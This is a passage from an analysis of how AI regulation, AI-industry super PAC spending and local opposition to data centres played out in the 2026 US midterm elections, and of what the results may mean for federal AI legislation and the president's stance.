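In the races Public First entered, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which side of the AI industry had paid for the advertisements. The group wanted AI rules and backed candidates from both parties, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. One winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. In a Florida district the two sides reversed their usual pattern, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

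A super PAC's win rate can mislead, because the group can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

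Some observers attribute the wave partly to AI. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can sincerely call an issue important when a pollster mentions it, even if it didn't change their vote. A better test would compare similar districts with and without the advertisements, or show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

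### A contest inside one party

A Democratic congressional primary in New York in June is more useful evidence, because a swing between parties could not have decided it. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had championed AI regulation. According to Citation Needed's counts, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than on any other candidate, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him, more than half of its recorded spending.

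Outspending the industry wasn't enough to elect Bores. Leading the Future didn't celebrate his loss, and a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the loss. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had by then gained very little from their spending on 35 elections.

The same week, a Republican showed that a politician could defy Trump on AI and still win office. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more open about their products. He ran for the state Senate attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won. Fiefia is the kind of surprising validator that Bristow and colleagues would want to protect, though he also won by attacking the industry.

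### What voters decided about data centres

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, by Gage's count. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes reports that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter and that Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data centres that wanted tax breaks.

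Trump had carried all three of those states in 2024 and had warned that communities which rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Left-wing and right-wing populists both opposed the data centres. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) had described the same alliance in September.

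These votes fit both views of partisanship. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies, and this plainly didn't turn voters in Ohio or Florida against the cause, much as garrison would predict. But people voting on a local measure are deciding on a proposal rather than choosing between a Democrat and a Republican, so someone could vote for Republican candidates and against a data centre on the same day without feeling disloyal.

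Most of these voters probably weren't thinking about catastrophic risk. The consultancy Penta Group contrasts worries about the electricity grid, water and local communities with the fear of losing work to AI, which divides the parties more. A resident can object to noise and higher bills without having an opinion on whether AI could escape human control. The Perry measure was about the terms on which companies could build, and even an outright ban on building wouldn't require anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

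The votes may still affect catastrophic risk, whatever the voters intended. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that slowed the training of more powerful models, researchers would have more time to work on controlling them. But companies could build in friendlier states or abroad, and these votes give them no reason to be more careful.

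### What Congress and the president may do

The election matters more for what Congress can now pass than for what it reveals about AI money. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published on 4 November, that AI hadn't decided most people's votes but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House, so they would need only four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Hashim expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

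That law would still need Trump's signature. To override a veto, Democrats with those numbers would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, even if all their own members voted to override. The morning after the election, Hashim made an informed guess that the defeat might make Trump more likely to sign, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers he followed.

Democrats may not stay united either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that many different kinds of Democrat won, and that they agree little about what to do.

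Politicians can also combine partisan appeals with bipartisan work. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, wrote a bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. After the election, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her appeal to Democrats puts pressure on Republicans, and the joint bill gives them something they can vote for.

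The voluntary accord that Trump signed with company leaders in September 2026 is the best test so far of whether pressure moves him. He endorsed its internal and external reviews about two weeks after calling fear of AI a hoax, which looks like the kind of retreat Garrison describes. But Democrats, company heads and some Republicans were all pressing him, so nobody can tell from the timing which of them he was responding to.

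The accord also offers some encouragement to people who want to avoid a party fight. When a Republican president endorses outside reviews, other Republicans can support them without seeming to join the Democrats. But the accord includes only terms the companies were willing to accept, and Trump can cite it as a reason not to sign a law. He still opposed robust regulation after the midterms, so pressure has so far changed his rhetoric about AI more than his requirements for the companies that build it.
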